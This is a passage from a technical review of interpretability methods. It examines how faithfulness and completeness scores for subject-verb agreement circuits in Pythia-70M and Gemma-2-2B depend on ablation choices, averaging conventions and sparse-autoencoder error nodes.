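Searching for the smallest circuit makes these patterns more likely. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness contains all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit with the best completeness contains all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. In a model with one AND gate and one OR gate that contribute equally, the smallest faithful circuit has a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness score of 0.5, because the OR input left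 out of the circuit still works after the circuit is removed. The smallest complete circuit has a completeness score of 0 but a faithfulness of only 0.5, because its AND gate lacks an input.

The search method also affects which nodes the circuit includes. If two nodes are fully redundant inputs to an OR gate, swapping in the partner's value for either one changes nothing, because the other still has the same effect. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient-based estimates of such swaps miss the inputs of OR gates altogether. Starting from the partner sentence and restoring original values finds OR gates but misses AND gates. They propose running both searches and comparing the results. Inputs found only by the first search belong to AND gates, and those found only by the second belong to OR gates. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while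 AND gates often joined paths with different functions that the model needed together.

### Completeness in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use "completeness" in a third sense. Their attribution graphs describe how a model processes a single prompt, using transcoder features and error nodes for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) provide software for making such graphs, called *circuit-tracer*, and one of their examples is Gemma-2-2B's prediction after "The keys on the cabinet".

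The scores measure how much influence on the output comes through features instead of error nodes. To calculate influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other is

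B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix. They then calculate two scores:

- The graph completeness score is the share of edges that come from features or input tokens and not from error nodes. Edges into influential nodes count for more.
- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the input tokens and reaches the output entirely through features.

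The graph completeness score and the replacement score both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, whereas lower is better for the completeness score for circuits. Only the graph completeness score gives partial credit for nodes that get some of their input from error nodes. Suppose a chain runs from an input token through two features to the output, and each feature and the output get 80% of their input from the chain and 20% from an error node. The graph completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51.

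The gap between the scores therefore tends to grow with the length of the paths. On one prompt, a graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph from ordinary transcoders, which handle one layer each, scored 0.78 and 0.37. Ordinary transcoders generally give longer paths. On another prompt, their paths averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer transcoder.

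Graph scores also depend on how much of the graph researchers keep, because pruned features count as errors. Pruning one graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. Neuronpedia's scores for smaller subgraphs, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines them, credit only the features that a user has grouped. A low score may thus reflect a poor transcoder or a small graph.

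These scores divide up the influence in an intact run, without ablating anything, whereas faithfulness measures what the model does after researchers have removed something. The error nodes' share of the influence can therefore understate or overstate the effect of removing them. Suppose a feature becomes active only if its input exceeds 0.95, and it gets 0.9 from other features and 0.1 from an error node. The error node has 10% of the influence, but removing it switches the feature off. Now suppose a feature gets 1.0 from other features, 0.5 from one error node and −0.5 from another. With absolute values, the error nodes have half of the influence, but removing both leaves the feature's input at 1.0.

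The graphs also differ from feature circuits in how attention is handled. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they include the information that attention moves to the verb's position but not why the model attended to the subject. Ablating nodes in a feature circuit can change the attention patterns, and the effect on the verb includes that change.

Influence still predicts the effect of an ablation reasonably well. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature and measured how much the later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence in the graph. They ablated only features in this test, so the result does not apply directly to error nodes.

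## How far do the scores depend on the way the circuit is tested?

Two teams can apply the faithfulness formula to the same circuit and get quite different scores. They may average over the sentences at different steps of the calculation, leave different layers untouched or replace the ablated nodes with different values. Some of these choices matter more for error nodes than for features.

### Averaging over sentences

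Marks and colleagues average each margin over all test sentences, then divide once. The alternative is to calculate a ratio for each sentence and then average the ratios. The two methods can give very different results even with only two sentences.

| | m(M) | m(∅) | m(C) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 5.00 |

The average of the two ratios is 2.63. The ratio of averages is (0.95 − 0.20) / (2.25 − 0.20) = 0.37.

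Sentence 2 causes the trouble because the intact model does hardly better on it than the fully ablated one. The denominator is just 0.1, so the circuit scores 5 even though its margin is only 0.4 higher than the model's. If the model's margin were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the denominator would be −0.1 and the score −5, although the model would have barely changed.

The ratio of averages is less sensitive to this because it is a weighted average of the same per-sentence ratios, with m(M) − m(∅) as the weight. Sentences for which this difference is small have little influence. Sentence 1 gets 98% of the weight and sentence 2 gets 2%.

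Papers use both conventions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, evaluate circuits on the same agreement data as Marks and colleagues and also use a ratio of averages. They compute the margin from logits instead of log probabilities, but the result is the same because a token's log probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, which cancels when one verb form is subtracted from the other. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, averages the ratios of individual prompts. It ablates with values from a second prompt that has a different answer, so the denominator is small mainly when the model is unsure about both prompts.

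Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tried both kinds of average on the name-completion circuit of Wang and colleagues. Averaging the ratios gave much higher scores, and a few prompts had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

The same problem affects subject-verb agreement. One team repeated the evaluation on Gemma-2-2B for agreement across a relative clause. They averaged the ratios and got a faithfulness of 0.833 for a circuit of about 1,000 nodes. Most of the extreme ratios came from sentences where the model's margin was between −1 and 1, the same range as the empty circuit's margins. When the team kept only the sentences with a margin above 4 (16,433 out of 50,538), the same circuit scored 0.526. Circuits of other sizes also lost about 0.3.

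On about half of the remaining sentences, the circuit did nearly as well as the full model, and on the other half it failed almost completely. Few scores were near the average.

This does not mean that the published scores are too high by 0.3. The team makes no claim about the original experiment, partly because the team chose the circuit's nodes by attribution patching, while Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients. The original scores are also ratios of averages, which give little weight to the sentences with unstable ratios. The filter removed these unstable ratios, but it also left only the sentences with the largest margins, which may be harder for a circuit to reproduce. A ratio of averages on the full dataset would have helped to separate these effects.

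The split into two groups is a problem for either kind of average. If all sentences have the same margin, a circuit that keeps half of it on every sentence scores 0.5, and so does one that keeps all of it on half of the sentences and none on the rest. The first circuit contains part of a mechanism that works on every sentence, while the second may contain a whole mechanism that the model uses only for some. Miller and colleagues also found large differences between prompts for the name-completion circuit, and they recommend reporting the worst case along with the average. This would be easy for agreement, since Arora and colleagues, following Marks and colleagues, test each sentence structure on just 40 pairs.

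### The untested early layers

Marks and colleagues skip the first third of each circuit because the test sentences contain new words. Suppose the search finds an early feature for "managers", but a test sentence has "doctors" instead. The feature for "doctors" is not in the circuit, so the test would replace it with its average and erase the information that the noun is plural. The circuit would get a low score even if the model handles both nouns the same way.

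In their preprint, Marks and colleagues start the evaluation of Pythia-70M at layer 2, so the embedding and layers 0 and 1 run normally regardless of which of their nodes are in the circuit. Together, the embedding and these two layers have 7 of the model's 19 sites per token.

This can change only m(C), which will usually be higher because the later nodes receive intact input. Both ends of the scale stay the same. The intact model has no ablations, and the empty circuit still gives the same output for singular and plural subjects because the test averages everything in the last layer.

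The score therefore measures how much of the margin the circuit's later nodes keep when the early layers give them perfect information. It does not test how the model recognises that "managers" is plural. In the Pythia circuit for agreement across a relative clause, the features for a noun's number extend from the embedding to layer 4. The circuit's score would be the same if it lacked an important feature in the embedding or the first two layers, or contained a wrong one there. This gap in the test is largest for simple agreement. Marks and colleagues describe a first step in which early layers detect the subject's number and a second in which later layers promote the matching verb form, and the test covers mainly the second.

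Error nodes in the early layers also go untested when the evaluation starts at layer 2. Even if researchers remove all the error nodes from the circuit, the SAE errors before layer 2 still reach the later layers. Any part of the agreement effect that depends on those errors will be credited to the features.

A test on new combinations of the training words would avoid the mismatch and could include every layer. It would not show whether the early features generalise to other nouns, but many of them probably should not if each one detects a single word.

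Other researchers also exclude early layers, sometimes with more serious consequences for the scale. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ablates only MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards when it tests a circuit, but also ablates the attention heads for its zero point. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score above 0, because the attention heads would still be working, whereas an empty circuit in the agreement tests always scores exactly 0.

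### What replaces an ablated node

Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method on three circuits that other researchers had published, none of which was for subject-verb agreement. One completes a sentence with the right name, one fills in a variable name in a Python function's documentation, and one recalls which sport an athlete plays. The table shows some of the changes they made.

| Circuit | Change in method | Effect on the score |
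|---|---|---|
| Names | Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher |
| Names | Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower |
| Names | Ablate at all tokens, not only where the circuit leaves a node out | Lower |
| Names | Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Python | With edges, use averages instead of values from another prompt | Much higher |
| Sports | Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Much lower |

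Wang and colleagues got their score of 87% for the name circuit by ablating nodes, although they described the circuit as a set of edges. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes the input to only one of them. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. They find this worrying because this version of the test best fits the original hypothesis.

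For the sports circuit, the bottom of the scale depends on the replacement values. If researchers replace everything in the model with averages, it guesses among three sports and is right about a third of the time. If they use values from another prompt, it is never right, because that prompt is always about an athlete from a different sport. In that case, a score of 0% means the model has followed the other prompt, not that it has no information.

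Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task", and a toy model shows why. Its weights were written by a compiler instead of learned, so the correct circuit is known. At each token, the model outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit must include the edge, but ablation with values from another input leaves the information intact, so the edge can be left out. The model therefore has two correct circuits, one for each kind of ablation.

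Under mean ablation, an agreement circuit only has to choose between the singular and plural forms, because the averages already supply the information that a verb comes next. This suits the search method of Marks and colleagues, which gives an attribution score of 0 to any feature with the same value on both sentences of every pair, and so leaves it out of the circuit even if the model needs it. Mean ablation preserves such a feature, while zero ablation would remove it and could make the circuit fail. A high faithfulness score under mean ablation is therefore evidence about how the model handles number, but not about how it predicts that a verb comes next.

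Newer papers use different ablation methods. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with averages, since zero is an arbitrary value for most components. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that fewer edges carry a given behaviour, ablates with values from a second prompt. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of two of its circuits for the Python task fell to 0.00, while a circuit for the same task in a third model still reached 0.92. The circuits that stayed accurate when the ablation method changed generally kept most of the model's edges.

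Mean ablation was the more lenient method in Miller and colleagues' tests, but in *Circuit Condensation* it sometimes lowered scores drastically. Ablation methods therefore have no fixed ranking from easy to hard, and there is no simple way to convert a score from one method to another. A circuit may score best under the method researchers used to find it. The choice of method also affects small circuits more than large ones, because testing a small circuit means ablating more of the model.

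The agreement scores also don't test the circuits' edges. Marks and colleagues ablate only nodes, so each node in the circuit can affect every later node in it, even if the graph has no edge between them. A circuit with the same nodes but the wrong edges would get the same score. Arora and colleagues tested edges on the agreement data, but in a larger model and with neurons instead of features. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of over 80%.

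### Averages and zeros for an error node

Many features are inactive at a given token in every sentence of the dataset, so their average there is 0 and replacing them with the average is the same as replacing them with zero. The two methods usually differ for an error node. An SAE error is almost never exactly zero, and its average at one position of one sentence structure usually isn't either. The constant b in the SAE can cancel the average error over general text, but it can't separately cancel the average error at a specific position, such as the second word of every sentence about an athlete.

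Suppose the error at the subject is (0.5, 0.2) in every singular sentence and (0.5, −0.2) in every plural one. The two methods then give:

| Method | Replacement | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ablation | (0.5, 0) | The number of the subject |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | The number of the subject and a constant part |

The constant part of the error contains no information about which verb form to use, but later layers may still rely on it. Zero ablation removes it, leaving those layers with only the SAE reconstruction. If the agreement margin then drops, the error may have contained the subject's number, the later layers may be malfunctioning on unusual input, or both. Mean ablation removes most of this ambiguity, so it is better for measuring how much information about number the errors contain. Zero ablation is better for measuring how the model would perform with only the SAE reconstructions.

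The averages are not entirely natural inputs either. No sentence produces the error (0.5, 0), because every subject is either singular or plural. If the errors of different sentences point in many directions, their average will also be much shorter than any of them, so mean ablation will be close to zero ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose a third option, which is to replace a component with the constant that least harms the model's performance on the task. For an error node, this would be the single vector that best preserves performance when it replaces the error in every sentence. Any remaining loss in performance would then be due more to how the error varies between sentences and less to a poor choice of constant.

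### Recomputed or frozen errors

An error node that stays in the circuit also needs a value during the test. Researchers can either recompute the error from the activation in the ablated run or keep its value from the intact run. Marks and colleagues define the error as a function of the current activation and ablate only the nodes outside the circuit, which implies that they recompute it. Arora and colleagues, who built on their code, describe the test in the same way, with the nodes that are not ablated computing as usual.

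The difference could be large. Imagine an error node in layer 4 that gets all its information about the subject from a feature in layer 3, and suppose this feature is not in the circuit:

- If researchers recompute the error, it is the same for singular and plural subjects, because the feature is fixed at its average. The error node contributes nothing to the margin.
- If they freeze the error, it still contains the number of the subject, although the test has cut the route by which the number got there. The circuit could get a high score with no working path from the subject to the verb.

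Freezing the errors would also distort the completeness score. After researchers remove the circuit, the frozen errors in the rest of the model would still supply the right answer, making the circuit look less necessary than it is. Frozen errors are still useful for explaining the model's output on a single prompt. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues treat them as constants, which is reasonable as long as nobody ablates the nodes that feed into them.

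Recomputing also has a weakness, because the SAE in the ablated run receives an activation that is partly made up of averages and may not resemble its training data. The SAE will probably reconstruct this activation less well, so the error can become larger or point in a new direction. An error node may then pass on distortions caused by the ablations along with the information it normally carries. Feature activations can be distorted too, but each feature's direction stays fixed.

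### Scores above 1

Ablating nodes that favour the wrong verb form can push a score above 1. Suppose the circuit's nodes add 5 to the agreement margin, the other nodes subtract 1, and the empty circuit has a margin of 0, so the intact model has a margin of 4. Ablating the other nodes raises the margin to 5, which gives a faithfulness of 5/4 = 1.25. If the circuit is ablated instead, the margin falls to −1, which favours the wrong form, and the completeness score is −1/4 = −0.25.

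The node threshold does not prevent this, because the circuit includes nodes that strongly favour the wrong form but leaves out those that favour it weakly. There may be thousands of these weak nodes, and their effects can add up. This is one possible reason for scores like the 3.48 for sentences that are easy to misread, and it would also explain why such a score can fall towards 1 as the circuit grows.

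A set of heads can thus score high because of what researchers removed rather than what they kept. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from a study of attention heads and low-resource languages. Under zero ablation, a comparison set of heads called "Near-zero" had the highest faithfulness in several languages, above even the circuit. Yet removing these heads did much less harm than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the ablation had switched off interfering heads, or that the model had redundant ones.

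Researchers who compare many circuits have to decide what to do with such scores. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two common summaries of faithfulness across circuit sizes, and itself uses a cap. If a small circuit scores 0.5 and a larger one 1.5, and both sizes count equally, the results are:

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (higher is better) | (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 | 1.0 |
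| Average distance from 1 (lower is better) | (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 | 0.5 |
| Average score, capped at 1 (higher is better) | (0.5 + 1.0) / 2 | 0.75 |

The average score looks perfect, although neither circuit behaves like the model. Measured by distance from 1, both circuits are equally wrong. If scores are capped at 1, the circuit with the higher score counts as perfect.

None of these summaries helps if high and low scores have already cancelled out in the average over sentences. A circuit that scores 1.6 on half of the sentences and 0.4 on the other half has a faithfulness of 1 if the sentences are weighted equally. Its distance from 1 is zero and the cap does not apply, even though the circuit does not match the model on any sentence.

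## How much of the agreement effect passes through error nodes?

No single percentage describes how much of the agreement effect passes through error nodes. In one test on Gemma-2-2B, averaging out the residual-stream errors at the last token removed 87% of the agreement margin, which suggests that most of the effect passes through errors. But Marks and colleagues eliminated the margin in the same model by ablating just a few features and leaving every error node in place, which suggests that most of it passes through features. These results are compatible because a route from the subject to the verb may need features at some points and errors at others.

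The errors' share ranges from 1% to 99% on other measures, depending on whether they count variance, nodes or the individual values that can vary within the nodes.

### What the SAEs miss on ordinary text

The simplest approach is to measure how well the SAEs reproduce the activations. For each site in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues report the share of the variance the SAE explains and how much the model's prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activation at that site alone, discarding the error. The last column of the table converts this rise into the typical fall in the probability the model gives to the actual next token.

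| Site | Variance explained | Rise in loss (nats) | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 96% | 0.17 | 16% |
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 | 1–5% |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 | 6–14% |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 | 21–44% |

The SAEs for the residual stream explain about as much variance as the others, but their errors increase the model's loss far more. Even the least harmful residual reconstruction raises the loss by 0.24 nats, more than the increases from all six attention reconstructions added together (0.16 nats).

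Explained variance is also a poor guide to the added loss within each type of site. The attention SAE in layer 4 explains the least variance of any SAE, 83%, but adds the least loss, 0.01 nats. The MLP SAE in layer 2 explains 99% and adds 0.11 nats. One possible reason is that a few very large coordinates can dominate the variance. An SAE that reconstructs those accurately will explain most of the variance even if it misses smaller ones that later layers use.

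A third figure, the share of the loss recovered, makes the sites look more alike than they are. It is 0% if the reconstruction is no better than setting the activation to zero, and 100% if it is as good as the original. The residual SAE in layer 3 and the attention SAE in layer 4 both recover 95%. But zeroing the residual stream raises the loss by about 12 nats, while zeroing one attention output raises it by only about 0.2. The unrecovered 5% is therefore 0.58 nats for the residual SAE and 0.01 for the attention SAE.

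Like the variance, these losses are measured on general text. An SAE that loses details of rare names could raise the loss by half a nat and still preserve the subject's grammatical number perfectly.

### How many of the nodes are errors?

Marks and colleagues annotated an 86-node Pythia circuit for agreement across a relative clause. Their summary diagram sorts the nodes into three groups, which contain 48 features and 8 errors, 5 features and 4 errors, and 16 features and 5 errors. The total is 69 features and 17 error nodes, so errors are about 20% of the nodes.

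This is a lot, given how few error nodes there are. A six-token sentence has 114 in Pythia, and 15% of them are in the circuit. On general text, the SAEs have about 1,900 active features per token across all 19 sites, or roughly 11,000 for six tokens. The circuit's 69 features are about 0.6% of that. An error node is therefore around 24 times as likely as an active feature to pass the threshold. This is understandable, since an error node contains everything its SAE missed.

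Error nodes make up 20% of the circuit's nodes, but this share depends heavily on the size of the circuit. Lowering the node threshold can add thousands of features, while the total number of error nodes can never exceed 114. Errors can therefore make up at most 8% of a circuit with 1,500 nodes, though their effect on the verb need not shrink. If we instead count the numbers that can vary from sentence to sentence, error nodes account for 99% of them, because the 17 error nodes have 512 each, or 8,704 in total, and the 69 features have one each.

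Neither count measures a share of the effect, because a node that barely passes the threshold counts as much as one with ten times its score. The 20% also describes the composition of a circuit that keeps only about a fifth of the margin (faithfulness 0.21).

The corresponding Gemma circuit has 223 nodes and the same faithfulness. Counting only its error nodes would understate how much remains unexplained, because some features also lack an interpretation. Some of Gemma's features are active mainly on the marker that opens every text, and these can have large effects on the output. Marks and colleagues could not interpret them and left them out of their annotations.

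### Faithfulness with and without the error nodes

Ablation comes closer to measuring the effect itself. Marks and colleagues gradually lowered the node threshold and plotted the faithfulness and completeness of the growing circuits, averaged over the four sentence structures. They did the same for circuits of neurons, which have no error nodes.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Features and errors needed for most of the margin | About 100 | About 500 |
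| Neurons needed for half of the margin | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Features to ablate to eliminate the margin | A few | A few |
| Neurons to ablate to eliminate the margin | Hundreds | Thousands |

Faithfulness differs between the structures behind these averages. The 86-node circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.21, although about 100 nodes recover more than half of the margin on average. Agreement across a relative clause is probably harder to capture than simple agreement, but faithfulness may also rise steeply around this size.

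The circuits in the first row of the table can include error nodes. When Marks and colleagues replaced all the error nodes with their averages, the circuit's faithfulness stayed below a ceiling, however many features it included. The gap between this ceiling and 1 is the part of the margin that the model cannot produce when its errors no longer vary from sentence to sentence. Of all the measures, this gap comes closest to showing how much of the agreement effect passes through error nodes, but it is incomplete for Pythia because the test leaves the errors before layer 2 in place.

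Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less harm. Marks and colleagues conclude that the severe disruption to the model comes from removing the residual stream errors.

### Do these results replicate?

Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M but used relevance patching instead of integrated gradients to choose the nodes. They tested three of the four structures, leaving out simple agreement. About 100 features again accounted for most of the margin, and ablating a few nodes again cut it drastically. Removing the residual errors also did more harm than removing the attention and MLP errors.

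The replication's one difference was that circuits chosen by relevance patching were more faithful than those chosen by integrated gradients when the attention and MLP errors were removed. Some of the shortfall in the original curve may therefore come from a poor choice of features rather than from information that only the errors contain. The replication used the same SAEs, so it can't show whether the results hold for others.

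The team that repeated the evaluation on Gemma-2-2B, for agreement across a relative clause, also found that the residual errors matter most. They tested this directly by removing the residual errors while keeping those on attention and MLP outputs, whereas Marks and colleagues had to infer the role of the residual errors from the difference between two curves.

The 87% at the start of this section comes from the same team. They kept every feature in the model and averaged out the residual errors at the last token before the verb, in all but the last two of the 26 layers. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. The result covers only sentences where the full model's margin was above 4. Part of the drop may come from giving later layers unnatural input, so the result doesn't show that the errors contained 87% of the information about grammatical number.

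Arora and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features on the same agreement data for Gemma-2-2B. Circuit size did not differ significantly between the two, although a larger SAE normally leaves smaller errors. This is less surprising given that they allowed error nodes in the circuits. If a larger SAE moves some information from an error node into features, the circuit can include that information either way. To find out whether better SAEs reduce the dependence on errors, researchers need the curve without error nodes.

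### Why residual errors do the most damage

An SAE on the residual stream rewrites the whole running sum, and Lieberum and colleagues also use this to explain its larger effect on prediction loss. Suppose the SAE after layer 2 leaves the grammatical number of "managers" in its error. Replacing this error with its average, as the test does, removes the number from that token's stream. Layer 3 can then recover it only if another token already carries a copy, but the test rewrites the other tokens' streams too.

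If the subject's number is already in the stream, it passes by the attention and MLP SAEs untouched.

Losses in the residual stream can also build up. Suppose the features of every residual SAE keep 90% of the signal about number. In Pythia, the test rewrites the stream after each of layers 2 to 5, which leaves

0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the signal.

In Gemma, skipping the first third of the model leaves about 17 layers, and the signal falls to

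0.9¹⁷ ≈ 17%.

Now suppose that each attention and MLP SAE loses 10% of what its component adds to the residual stream. If these contributions are independent and just add up, 90% of the total remains, however many layers there are. In a real model, later contributions can depend on earlier ones, so these losses can also compound, but information already in the stream doesn't have to pass through another of these SAEs.

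The calculation for the residual stream assumes that every SAE loses a different part of the signal. If they all miss the same 10%, only the first one removes anything, and 90% survives. The loss could also be larger than calculated, because each later SAE receives a stream that earlier ones have already damaged and may reconstruct it less well than normal activations. Measuring the loss from inserting one reconstruction is therefore not enough to predict the loss from removing all the errors together.

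### Why agreement also fails without the features

If removing errors is so harmful, it may seem odd that ablating a few features eliminates the margin even with every error in place.

Suppose the subject's number takes a single route:

feature A → error B → feature C → verb.

Ablating any one of the three nodes removes the whole margin. This is true even of A, because the model then recomputes B without the grammatical number. If these results were read as shares of the margin, each node would get 100%.

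The completeness score falls to about 0 as researchers ablate features, so there is probably no separate route made only of error nodes with a large effect of its own. If such a route produced a third of the margin, the score would stay near 0.33 however many features they ablated. Errors could still be essential at several points on routes that also include features.

The result also doesn't show that the errors contain little information about number. In the example, B contains all of it until A is ablated.

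### Why the scores do not add up to 100%

Nodes in successive layers pass on the same effect, so adding up their attribution scores counts it again at each layer. Dividing the error nodes' total by the total for all nodes therefore doesn't give the percentage of the agreement effect that passes through error nodes.

The calculation makes more sense within a single layer. Everything that affects the verb has to pass through the residual stream after that layer, at one token or another, so the scores of the features and errors there add up to roughly the whole effect. The same is true after every layer, so adding up the scores after all six layers of Pythia would give about 600% of the effect, even without counting the attention and MLP outputs that feed into the stream.

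Arora and colleagues show that relevance patching, with the right rules, keeps the total score exactly the same from layer to layer when activations are compared with zero. With ordinary gradients, the total stays only approximately the same because the model is not linear.

Researchers could report a separate error share for each layer, but this still wouldn't tell them how much of the effect passes through an error somewhere. Let eᵢ be the share after layer i, and let E be the share of the effect that passes through at least one residual error. If no contributions are negative,

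max eᵢ ≤ E ≤ min(1, Σ eᵢ).

Suppose the errors carry 20% after each of six layers:

- If the same routes go through the errors every time, E is 20%.
- If the routes mix at random between layers, E is 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74%.
- If different routes go through the errors at each layer, E can reach 100%.

So even if a modest share of the effect passes through error nodes in every layer, the share for the whole model could be almost anything. Negative scores add to this uncertainty because they can cancel positive ones.

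### What feature edits add

Researchers can also change the features directly and see whether the verb changes. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, did this in Pythia-70M with SAEs they trained on attention and MLP outputs. They did not train SAEs on the residual stream, which they consider a harder-to-interpret mixture of everything upstream. When they removed features for plural nouns from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs. When they added the features to a singular subject, it produced plural verbs. They got similar results in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

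A few features at the subject are thus enough to control the verb. This is good evidence that the SAEs capture much of the subject's number where it enters the computation. We learn little about what happens afterwards, because the later layers run as usual after the edit. The edited number can pass through many residual errors on its way to the verb, as in the route from A to C.

The edits also show why an average share could mislead. Features for singular nouns and verbs were less effective than those for plural ones, and Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia marks the plural and represents the singular by the absence of that mark. Changing a plural subject to a singular one and making the reverse change may therefore involve different features, and perhaps different errors.

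Sentence structure and the choice of verb matter too. One attention feature affected the verb only when other words came between the subject and the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov also warn against testing only one pair of verbs. With "has" and "have", for example, a feature may matter because it helps form the perfect tense, not because it represents number. An error share measured on one structure and one verb pair could have the same problem.

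They also found that Pythia has more features that mark plural nouns than features that change the verb when edited. So finding the subject's number in an error would not prove that the model uses it there.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 32,000 agreement prompts from ten templates and edits features from sets of 50 to push the model towards the other verb form. Each prompt has one variant that changes the subject and, as a control, another that changes only a distracting noun, so the correct verb stays the same. A similar control for error nodes would help separate errors that carry the subject's number from those that respond to any noun.

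Any percentage would also depend on the SAEs. Marks and colleagues remarked that errors had a smaller share of the effect with better SAEs, but they judged quality informally and gave no figures, so it is unclear how far the share would fall with further improvements. The layer 4 attention SAE leaves the most variance unexplained but does the least damage, which is a reason not to judge quality by variance alone.

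## What do the error nodes contain, and what do they do across a relative clause?

Nobody has identified what the error nodes in the agreement circuits contain. In Gemma-2-2B, some of the errors at the last token before the verb vary with the subject's number, and removing the errors there nearly destroys agreement across a relative clause. Resetting about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values repairs most of the damage, so the errors may matter mainly because those features depend on them. The errors could contain features that the SAEs missed, unfinished versions of later features, or details that later layers need to work properly.

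### How much of an error is predictable?

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SAE errors on general text in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted the matrix B that best predicts the error ε(x) from the activation x. This splits the error into two parts:

ε(x) = Bx + η(x).

They call Bx the linear error and η(x), which the matrix fails to predict, the nonlinear error.

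The linear and nonlinear parts of the error probably have different causes. If an SAE has no feature for some direction, the error contains the activation's component along that direction, which a matrix applied to the activation can reproduce exactly. If the SAE has the feature but it activates only above a threshold, the error jumps at the threshold, and no matrix can reproduce the jump. Linear error is therefore more likely to contain features the SAE has not learned, while nonlinear error is more likely to come from the SAE itself. One version of *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* proposes a new type of error, which it calls "introduced error."

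The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The error's size was easier to predict, with a linear probe explaining 70% to 95% of the variance in its squared length. Gemma's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, which might explain some of this predictability but not all of it. If shrinkage were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but the similarity was about 0.5.

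Engels and colleagues found that wider SAEs left smaller errors, and that a smaller share of each error was linear. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across SAEs with similar sparsity. For example, if one SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, half of it linear, and a wider SAE leaves 15%, a third of it linear, the nonlinear error is 10% of the variance in both cases. In other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat.

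They also took one SAE from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each error. They rated the new features by having a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict where the feature would be active.

| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a wider SAE, in middle layers | Shrinks | Stays about the same |
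| Variance explained by a new SAE | 46% | 41% |
| Interpretability of the new features | About 5 points higher | About 5 points lower |
| Harm to the model's predictions | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |

The linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ only modestly. A new SAE explains almost as much of the nonlinear error as of the linear error, so the nonlinear error contains more than noise. Later layers are sensitive to both.

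Engels and colleagues replaced the SAE's quick selection of active features with a step-by-step search for the best combination. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part of the error. SAE reconstructions from the previous layer could predict only about 10% of the error at layer 20, so most of an error is not a simple function of the features just before it. This makes it hard to explain an error node by looking at its inputs.

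An SAE's error also depends on its training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B on clinical text alone. Their errors were smaller than those of the Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of the error was nonlinear. Training an SAE on sentences with relative clauses might similarly turn some of the linear error into features.

These figures don't show where the subject's grammatical number is encoded. It could be in a tiny part of either kind of error. The agreement prompts are also only a few tokens long, but Engels and colleagues excluded the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily.

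### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

An early experiment on GPT-2 small suggested that SAE errors change the model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. It replaced each activation with its SAE reconstruction, and then with a random vector at the same distance from the original. It measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero if the model's next-token probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. In the residual stream, the reconstructions had 2.2 to 4.5 times the effect of the random vectors. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The residual stream ratio was still above two when only a single token's activation was replaced, so the gap did not come only from errors adding up over many tokens.

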